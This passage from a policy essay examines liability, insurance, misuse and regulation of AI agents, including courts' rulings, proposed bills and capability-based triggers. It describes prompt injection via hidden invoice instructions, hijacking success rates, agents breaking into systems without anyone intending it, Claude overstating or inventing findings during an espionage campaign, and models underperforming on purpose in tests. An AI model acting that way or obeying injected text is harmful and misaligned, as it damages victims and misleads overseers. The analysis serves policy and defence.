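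The law fits better when a company deliberately sends its agent to a website whose owner doesn't want it there. Perplexity's shopping agent logged into users' Amazon accounts at their request. A federal court temporarily blocked this in March 2026, finding that the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's. By June the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, the furniture supplier could ban purchasing agents from its site and take action against a company that kept sending them. But platforms could use the same power to shut out agents that compete with their own services or let customers avoid their advertising.

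### The alleged liability gap

In October 2026 Weil warned that an agent might commit what the law would treat as a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The remark appears in Stanciuc's account of a Bloomberg report. In the chairs case, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent did something that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a person had done it.
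2. The agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be liable.
3. No human employee committed a wrong for which an employer would have to answer.
4. No person intended or knew about the break-in, so nobody broke the hacking law.
5. Everyone took reasonable care, or the supplier can't prove otherwise.
6. The supplier can't prove a defect, the activity wasn't abnormally dangerous, and no contract covers the loss.

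If all six premises are true, nobody is liable. The first four hold in many cases, but the fifth and sixth vary. If the software company had no filter in place, it was probably negligent and there is no liability gap. The gap is therefore narrower than Weil's remark might suggest on its own, although Weil said only that such a case could happen.

People may also get nothing when a neighbour's well-made and well-maintained machine damages their property, but an agent is better compared with the person whose job it does. If a human buyer for a restaurant chain hacked a supplier to get a lower price, the buyer would be liable, and the chain might be too because the buyer was trying to serve its interests. If the chain replaces the buyer with an agent, the supplier loses both claims. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by automating a job, even if the agent caused exactly as much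 harm as the employee.

### What courts and regulators have already decided

Companies have tried to defend themselves by arguing that the machine was responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. *Who Owns the Agent?* concludes from the case that a company is responsible for anything that acts on its website.

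That lesson goes further than the decision does. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The furniture supplier, by contrast, has no relationship with the software company, and the company may have been careful. The tribunal also handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. In June 2026, a German court reached a similar result when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users could check them.

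California has made the principle law. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. Under AB 316, the software company cannot blame the agent, but the supplier still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other basis for its claim.

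*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), published on 30 October, sets out how existing law in the United Kingdom applies to personal AI agents. The DRCF is a forum of four UK regulators, which cover competition, financial services, data protection and communications. The regulators also describe their current work and how they plan to keep coordinating it as more people use these agents. In November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

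Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In Ashurst's example, a payment agent that used personal data to commit fraud on a streaming service could concern all four regulators, which would then need to coordinate. But a regulator's statement doesn't give the supplier a new right to damages. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

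Andrew Ferguson, who heads the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says existing consumer protection law already covers what agents do. Ferguson compares an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do, and thinks describing agents as if they were people is an attempt to shield companies. The comparison works when someone gave the harmful instruction, but less well in the example of the chairs, where the owner's instruction was harmless.

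The Air Canada decision and AB 316 reject the excuse that an autonomous agent is responsible for its own actions. They don't defeat Weil's argument, because it doesn't rely on that excuse. In the chairs case, the argument relies on the supplier being unable to prove any recognised fault or defect. Closing that gap would require changing what the supplier has to prove.

### Proposals to change the law

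| Proposal | Who would pay | What must be proved | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley–Murphy) | Operators and developers of agents that hack | A guilty state of mind for operators; missing safeguards for developers | Bill in the US Senate |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft in the US House |
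| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | A defect, damage and a causal link | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Companies at fault | Fault, with help in proving the cause | Withdrawn |

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that a violation no longer requires a person who meant to hack. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that liability could be criminal as well as civil. The fullest account is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable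 measures to prevent it. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

Most of the best models can hack, so their developers could rarely deny knowing it. The case against the AI company would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is close to the ordinary negligence test. The bill would therefore help the supplier only if the AI company had been careless. The restaurant owner would not be liable, and the software company would be liable only if it knew of the danger, for example from earlier break-ins.

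The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that lawfully logged in and ordered 60,000 chairs by mistake. The bill's prospects are uncertain because Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's draft would close more of the gap. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The supplier could then claim from the AI company without showing what a better safeguard would have cost.

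The main problem with such a rule is that the deployer may control the cheapest precaution. If the AI company pays for the harm when a software company leaves out a filter, the software company has less reason to buy one. The AI company could require filters in its contracts and recover the money from customers who don't use them. That works with customers who pay for access to the model, but much less well with someone who has downloaded a model and runs it independently.

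A broader draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also override state AI laws, possibly including AB 316, depending on the final wording.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker is liable for a defect even if nobody proves it was careless, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Both changes address real problems with agents, but the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It would cover a family whose photos an agent destroyed, but not the furniture supplier. It also applies only to products that a company has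 put on the market or into service, so it probably wouldn't cover a break-in by an unreleased model during a test.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, could have helped business victims. A claimant would still have had to prove fault, but in some cases a court could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. Some members of the European Parliament now want new legislation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says they worry that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies run experiments that cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act lets the Commission fine companies, but the fines go to public funds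 and don't pay for repairing the supplier's records.

### Can lawsuits replace rules?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable".

There is a good case for relying on liability. A regulator must decide in advance which precautions every company should take, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm can look for the cheapest effective ones. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that liability gives companies a financial reason to test for risks before release. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil argues that harms from AI are likely to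 be fairly traceable to particular systems and companies, so lawsuits are a suitable tool.

The weak point is the reliance on "existing" law. Weil (2026) supports liability as an incentive in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, but wants to change the law so that it provides one. Bessent's own standard, that creators are liable for what they build, is closer to Trahan's draft than to current negligence law, under which a careful creator may not be liable.

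Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that it is too early to rely on tort law (the law of civil wrongs) because norms for AI are still forming, and that differing state rules would hurt smaller developers, as reported in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025). The concern about norms is reasonable for negligence, which depends on norms of care, but strict liability depends on them much less. Frazier wanted a federal moratorium on state AI rules, which Weil thought would leave a vacuum.

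Even with better law, three problems would remain. One is that companies can go bankrupt. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, and that spending $50,000 a year would remove the risk. The precaution would save society an expected $1 million a year. But the start-up can lose at most $2 million, so the precaution saves it only $20,000 a year in expected damages, and the company is better off taking the risk.

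Victims may also fail to discover or prove what happened. If the supplier could prove its case only 30% of the time, the software company's expected bill for leaving out the $30,000 filter would fall from $40,000 to $12,000, so it would save money by being careless. The true figure may be even lower than 30%, since neither of the organisations that Anthropic first contacted about its models' break-ins had noticed them. Logs are often the best evidence, and the defendant usually holds them. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects this view to push companies towards keeping detailed records of who authorised each task and with what permissions.

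Finally, some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. No developer could compensate a country for a long failure of its power grid, and damages can't compensate people who have died. Weil agrees that existing tort law doesn't adequately deter very large harms. In an earlier paper, he proposed awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm that nobody could pay for, the expected harm is $10 million. If the system is also expected to cause two smaller incidents, a court could add $5 million to the damages in each.

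This would give developers a reason to worry about catastrophes before one happened, but the court would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure, and a tenfold error would change the award tenfold. It also fails if the catastrophe comes first. Lawsuits can discourage many ordinary harms more flexibly than detailed rules can, but for harms too large for anyone to pay for, there is a strong case for also requiring some precautions in advance.

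Some officials who favour liability also use public enforcement. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR by the end of September, even though Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws.

### Insurance

Insurance can deal with part of the bankruptcy problem. If the law required the start-up to carry $100 million of cover, victims would get paid, and an insurer would charge at least $1 million a year for the risk. The start-up would then have a reason to spend $50,000 on removing the risk.

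The incentive works only if the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one. In the chairs example, under strict liability, fair premiums would be $40,000 without the filter and $8,000 with it, so a company that bought the $30,000 filter would save $2,000. If the insurer couldn't check and charged everyone the same, the company would save $30,000 by leaving the filter out. Insurers may therefore demand logs, tests of the agent or limits on its permissions, and could end up setting safety standards for companies that no regulator inspects.

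Agents are difficult to insure for two reasons. First, insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are few so far. Second, as Douglas argues in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, opaque models and their unpredictable failures make the legal concepts of foreseeability and causation harder to apply. An insurer that can't predict whether courts will hold its customer liable has to charge more to cover that uncertainty as well as the uncertainty about the agent.

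Claims may also arrive together, since agents that share a model can fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, reserves of about $21 million are enough in more than 99.9% of years. But the insurer needs $1 billion if a shared flaw leads to a claim from every company at once. Covering companies that use different models would reduce this risk only partly, because few developers supply the leading models.

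Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the US Price–Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must carry private insurance, the industry shares the cost of a larger accident, and the law caps their total liability. A similar scheme for the most capable agents would guarantee some compensation, but companies would ignore any harm above the cap, which is the same weakness as in the start-up example. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (August 2025) called for more research into combining approaches to liability for autonomous agents. One such combination would be compulsory insurance up to the amount insurers can cover, with direct safety rules for risks above that amount.

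## Deliberate misuse of agents

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an agent to cause harm. People who misuse agents will try to defeat safeguards and will adapt to each new one. Nobody was trying to defeat the measures that OpenAI took after the break-ins of July 2026, because no person had intended those break-ins.

Either an agent's own user or an outsider can deliberately misuse it. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. An employee who tells it to pay a false invoice misuses it directly. A fraudster could instead email the company an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to change a supplier's bank details. Researchers call this prompt injection. The agent's user is then one of the victims, and the fraudster doesn't need an account with any AI company.

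### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is possible because everything the agent reads goes into the same prompt as the user's goal. The model has learned to follow written instructions, and nothing in the prompt forces it to treat an email only as information. Developers train models to ignore instructions from outsiders, but the training doesn't always work.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now old, but the results illustrate how an attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 8 attempts for an even chance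 of hijacking Gemini 2.5 Pro and 139 for Claude Opus 4.5, and sending 139 emails costs almost nothing.

Real attack attempts aren't independent. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on several developers' models, so an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it against many companies. If the same text had failed 139 times, the next attempt with it would probably fail too.

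### Measuring the added harm

Criminals broke into computers long before agents existed, so a count of crimes that involved an agent overstates what agents have changed. For policy, the useful quantity is the added harm compared with what the same people could have done anyway:

added harm = attempts × change in success rate × harm per success

If nobody would have made an attempt without an agent, the baseline success rate for that attempt is zero. Suppose a gang tries to break into 20 companies a year and succeeds 5% of the time, and each success causes $200,000 of harm. The table compares two agents the gang might use.

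| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 20 | 5% | 1 | |
| Agent that doubles the gang's skill | 20 | 10% | 2 | $200,000 |
| Agent that is worse than the gang but very cheap | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | $3.8 million |

The cheap agent fails 99% of the time but causes 19 times as much added harm. An evaluator who looked only at how its skill compared with a human hacker's would have rated it harmless.

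The cheap agent lets the gang attack more targets, but the gang would probably attack the most valuable ones first, so the additional targets would be worth less. If the average harm per success fell to $20,000, the cheap agent would add only $200,000 in harm, the same as the skilled one. Skill also matters more for attacks that few people would attempt however little they cost, such as one on a national power grid.

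### An espionage campaign run largely by agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case from September 2025. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

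The group relied mostly on existing open-source tools, so the agents mainly saved it labour. In Anthropic's example of one stage, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If four hours of agent work needs ten minutes of a person's time, one person could supervise 24 intrusions at once. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. If checking its claims raised the person's time from ten minutes to 40, one person could supervise only six intrusions.

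Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report for omitting the technical traces that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such studies as dubious and accused their promoters of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Some of Anthropic's reasoning is also weak. Ordinary scanning software can also perform several operations per second, so that speed doesn't prove, as Anthropic says it does, that an AI was working autonomously. Anthropic had better evidence, since it could see what the group asked Claude to do, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

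The report also doesn't estimate what the group would have achieved without Claude. If, for example, five intrusions succeeded and the group's own hackers would have managed three in the same time, the agents added two. Anthropic calls the group well-resourced, so the number it would have managed without Claude is probably well above zero. Agents could add more harm when used by the less experienced groups that Anthropic expects to attempt similar attacks, because those groups could do almost nothing of this kind before.

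### Influence operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI rates such campaigns on a scale from 1, for those that stay on a single platform, to 6, for those that provoke a policy response or violence, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). None of the five operations that OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 scored above 2. The new Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one scored 4, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

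The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They released a fake audio clip in which a supposed water company employee said that Bolivia's government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim. The operators also ran a front research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

These ratings measure how far a campaign spread, and most of the Russian campaign's reach had little to do with AI. The unwitting staff produced most of the centre's research themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT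 for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get the operators caught. ChatGPT may have added almost no harm in this campaign.

The Iranian campaign had a lower rating but depended more on AI. Its operators used ChatGPT to write as seven invented journalists, and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such convincing articles a few years earlier. But readers mostly ignored the articles, many of which drew few comments or reactions on social media.

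Both groups seem to have used ChatGPT mainly as a writing tool, so the cases are weak evidence about agents. An agent could run thousands of fake accounts cheaply, but OpenAI found that stories planted in established outlets reached more people than fake accounts did. The operators seem to have lacked credibility more than they lacked text. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise expects AI to increase the quantity and quality of propaganda but is unsure whether such campaigns change public opinion.

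### Twice as many recorded software flaws

Publicly disclosed software flaws usually get a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Another cause, according to the public tracker Zero Day Clock, is that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

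Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the same share for the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

If the number of recorded flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, 50,000 recorded flaws include 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 include 1,400. Measured increases vary but are smaller than that. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives figures from Cisco's security researchers, and *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double* (Greig, 2026) gives Google's. The 2025 total for exploited flaws in the last row comes from VulnCheck (2026).

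| Comparison | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 with the previous six months (The Next Web) | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| October 2026 with a year earlier (Hinton) | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| January to August 2026 with all of 2025 (Greig) | Monthly number doubled during the period | 141, up from 127 |
| 2026 to 13 November with all of 2025 (Cornelißen) | 100,222, up from 48,150 | 1,363, up from 884 |

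VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and 1,363 by mid-November. If it used the same method for both counts, the monthly average more than doubled after June. Conclusions based on the mid-year figures may therefore already be too optimistic.

A doubling of exploited flaws wouldn't show that the danger had doubled. Flaws exist in software before anyone records them, and recording one usually leads to a fix. If AI finds 50,000 old flaws before attackers do and the makers repair them, users are safer even though the number of recorded flaws has risen. One exploited flaw in a popular product can also harm more people than a hundred in obscure ones, and the counts don't show whether attackers used AI.

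The share of published flaws that are exploited can also fall while attacks increase, if researchers record thousands of trivial flaws that nobody would attack. In the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was 80 days, so many flaws published in the autumn haven't had time to be counted as exploited. When the number of new flaws is rising quickly, this delay makes the current share too low.

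A better sign of faster attacks would be a rise in the number of flaws exploited soon after publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found about 200 exploited within 31 days in the first half of the year, almost the same as in 2025 and 2024. Only 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools showed signs of exploitation. A VulnCheck researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* concluded from such data that, so far, the best AI models were more likely to help defenders than attackers. That conclusion was fair for the first half of 2026 but needs checking against the autumn's figures.

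### What AI companies can do

A company that runs a model for its customers can refuse harmful requests, ban accounts, check who its customers are and give defenders a head start. Each measure affects a different part of the added-harm formula.

Filters and refusals make misuse less likely to succeed. In February 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But filters can rarely detect a person's intent. The group in Anthropic's espionage case posed as security testers, and each task it gave Claude looked legitimate by itself.

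A strict filter also blocks legitimate security testers. Suppose 990 testers and 10 attackers ask a model for help with hacking, and a filter stops 90% of the attackers and 10% of the testers. It stops 9 attackers and 99 testers. Under tiered access, the company checks customers' identities and exempts those it has verified. If 900 of the testers pass the check and no attacker does, the filter stops the same 9 attackers but only 9 testers. However, an attacker who steals a verified account bypasses the filter, and independent researchers may find it harder than employees of large firms to prove who they are.

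Account bans reduce the number of attempts only if a new account is expensive. Suppose a fraudster earns $1,000 per success and succeeds in 1% of attempts, so each attempt earns $10 on average. If a replacement account costs $50 and survives for 100 attempts, bans add only 50 cents to the cost of each. If identity checks raise the price of a replacement to $2,000, each attempt costs $20 and the fraud no longer pays. Raising the price works well against people who rely on many cheap attempts, but poorly against governments, which can afford the $2,000. Location checks are weaker still. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got around this with software that hides a user's location.

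Banned users can also switch to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. Companies can reduce this problem by warning each other, as Anthropic did after the espionage campaign.

None of these account controls stops a fraudster who hijacks somebody else's agent. Preventing that requires better training and action by the deployer, mainly by limiting the agent's permissions and requiring human approval for payments and other consequential actions.

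Giving defenders earlier access to a model lets them find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of its Mythos model. By May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had made 23,019 findings. The Next Web reported that patching couldn't keep up with the flaws Mythos found. Few of the findings have become published flaws. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVE entries to Anthropic by 9 November, equivalent to about 1.9% of the findings. VulnCheck called the findings underwhelming and said they had overwhelmed the software's maintainers, so minor findings and slow repairs may both help explain the small share.

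A head start does little for defenders if flaws are fixed only after it ends. Publishing a flaw can also help attackers find it. Google's researchers described a flaw that an AI agent had discovered in remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Funding maintainers and installing updates faster could therefore reduce harm more than finding another thousand flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already requires federal agencies to install fixes for the most dangerous flaws within three days.

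### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't see what people do with it, ban them or check their identities, and users can train it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Someone blocked from misusing a closed model can therefore switch to an open one.

Attackers can switch to open models, which weakens controls on closed models without making them useless. Suppose such controls block 90% of attacks, half of the blocked attackers switch to an open model, and they succeed half as often with it. Total harm then falls by about 68% instead of 90%. If every blocked attacker switched and the open model were just as good, the controls would achieve nothing. Their value depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and on whether defenders use the lag to fix flaws.

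Open models also help defenders. A hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending confidential code to an AI company, and a small security firm doesn't have to persuade anyone that it deserves access. Independent researchers can study the model directly. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers, which would otherwise decide who counts as a defender and what to charge them. Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse, since the spies in the Anthropic case used a closed one.

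Under the added-harm formula, regulators would compare a new open model with what attackers can already download. If an equally capable model is available, another adds little harm and may add useful competition. But a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, can pass this test one at a time and still greatly increase what attackers can do. Regulators should therefore also compare each release with a fixed starting point, such as what attackers could do a year earlier.

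The case for restricting a model is strongest if the model would make rare and very harmful attacks much easier and defenders couldn't prepare in time. The case is weak for most other models. A company can tighten a filter after discovering a mistake but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so any test of how much an open-weight model would help attackers has to happen before its release.

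## Linking rules to forecasts and measured capability

Testing an open-weight model before its release helps only if someone has already decided which result would stop the release. Similarly, a government can't tell whether to act on a forecast that agents have a 10% chance of causing some harm until it compares the harm with the cost of preventing it.

### When a probability justifies action

A simple rule is to act if:

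p × L × s > C

Here p is the chance of the harm if nobody acts, L is the loss, s is the share of the loss that the measure would avert, and C is the cost of the measure. If the measure costs 1, the loss is 40 and the measure would avert half of it, acting is worthwhile when p is above 1/(40 × 0.5), or 5%. The negligence test in the chairs case has the same form, with p and s combined into one number.

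The threshold is sensitive to how well the measure works. If companies can avoid a national rule by moving their work abroad, the rule might avert only a tenth of the loss, which would raise the threshold to 25%. A loss of 4,000 lowers the original threshold to 0.05%, but nobody has a track record long enough to show that they can tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.5% one. A forecast alone can't settle the question for losses that large, so people have to argue about how the harm would happen.

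The formula also requires the probability of the harm, but most forecasts of agents concern abilities. In the earlier example of programming jobs, using the 90% chance of the ability instead of the 9% chance of the job losses would lead someone to accept measures ten times too expensive.

The precision of a forecast matters only when the estimate is near a rule's threshold. The worked forecast gave 67%, with a plausible range from about 30% to 85%. Disagreement within that range doesn't affect whether a measure with a 5% threshold applies, because the whole range is above 5%.

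A legislator might want to write a forecast into law, for example by requiring safeguards when a prediction market puts the chance of a major incident above 5%. But companies could trade to hold the price down, and there may be no stable price. Suppose the chance is 10% without the safeguards and 2% with them. A price of 2% would not trigger the safeguards, so the true chance would be 10%, while a price of 10% would trigger them and lower the true chance to 2%. The market should instead forecast the chance of an incident if no safeguards applied.

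### The value of waiting

A government can sometimes do better by waiting for information. With a 10% chance of harm and the other numbers as before, acting now has an expected net benefit of 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. If a test will show within a year whether the danger is real, the government could wait and act only if it is, for an expected net benefit of 0.1 × (20 − 1) = 1.9. But this assumes that a late measure works as well as an early one. If it averts only half as much harm, the expected net benefit of waiting falls to 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9, and acting now is slightly better. Waiting is better only if the late measure averts more than 55% as much harm as the early one.

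Acting early is also less risky if the government can undo the measure. If repealing it after a year recovers 60% of its cost, acting now is worth 1.54, and a late measure has to avert at least 82% as much harm as the early one to be the better choice. This favours safeguards that expire unless legislators renew them, and more caution about decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

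### How much agents improve while a law is in preparation

The amount a late measure loses depends on how far agents improve in the meantime:

growth = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

If agents' horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, METR's November figure, they will be about 100 times longer (2^6.67) by the time a law that takes 24 months is finished. Legislators who start when the horizon is 40 hours would finish when it is about 4,000 hours, or two working years.

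| Lead time | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | 100-fold | 11-fold |

Rules can take much longer to take effect than the two years assumed here. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's human oversight rules for standalone high-risk systems will start in December 2027, more than six and a half years later.

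A hundredfold increase in the time horizon would not necessarily make agents a hundred times more dangerous. The 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's internal success rates rose by about 30% from March to October, and at that pace it would grow about 2.5-fold in two years. The faster benchmark trend is the better guide for hacking, because a program can check the result and an attacker needs only one success in many tries. The slower growth in OpenAI's internal data is more relevant to agents replacing office workers.

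### Dates, compute and measured capability

Legislators can shorten the lead time by passing a law that takes effect on a set date or when a specified condition is met. The main choices fail in different ways.

| Trigger | Gaming | Measurement failure | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Companies lobby to move it | None | The rule starts even if agents are still harmless |
| Training compute | Companies gain ability in ways the count leaves out | Small, since developers plan the number | Large but weak models |
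| Measured capability | Weak testing, or models that underperform on purpose | Tests run out of hard tasks | Early activation, if the rule allows a margin for error |

A fixed start date for a rule is easy to apply, but it does not adjust to what happens before then. The Digital Omnibus delayed the EU's high-risk AI rules by 16 months. At the November rate, agents' time horizons would grow 22-fold in that period.

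The EU AI Act also uses training compute, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a total its developer knows before training starts.

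Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such rules assume AI advances mainly through larger-scale pretraining, while companies are turning to models that reason for longer when people use them. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither threshold counts the compute a finished model uses to reason. Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, then in two years a model just under a fixed threshold will have abilities that now require nine times as much compute. The EU partly corrects for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. It also lets developers argue that a model above the threshold is harmless.

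Company safety frameworks base safeguards on measured capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, requires stronger safeguards when tests indicate "high" or "critical" ability in areas such as hacking. The company moved Astra into more secure environments in August because of early evidence of such ability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. Applying safeguards when in doubt reduces the risk from a faulty test but causes more false alarms.

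A government can work out the margin for error in advance. Suppose it needs six months to apply safeguards and wants them in place before agents reach a 1,000-hour horizon. The horizon will grow 3.2-fold in those six months, so the government has to start by the time the true horizon is about 315 hours. METR's choice of tasks alone can make an estimate wrong by a factor of two, so the trigger should be a published figure of about 160 hours. If the published figure is instead twice the true horizon, the safeguards will be in place about seven months early.

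The law must also specify what happens if nobody can produce a reliable figure. This is likely, since Kinniment and colleagues found that agents' capabilities are getting harder to measure. If the law treats a model without a figure as safe, companies gain from having models that are hard to test.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a related approach, in which auditors halt development if a company can't argue convincingly that its model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Westover also argues that stolen research could do harm even if the company never deploys a dangerous model, and that auditors under commercial pressure may approve dangerous models because nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable one is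 safe. Finally, the rule discourages companies from running tests in which their models might misbehave, according to Westover.

Those are good reasons not to rely on a late threshold alone, but they are weaker against a series of thresholds that starts with cheap requirements and moves to expensive limits. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) separates risk evaluation from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A threshold helps only with risk evaluation, so a government also needs the legal power and staff to enforce a stop.

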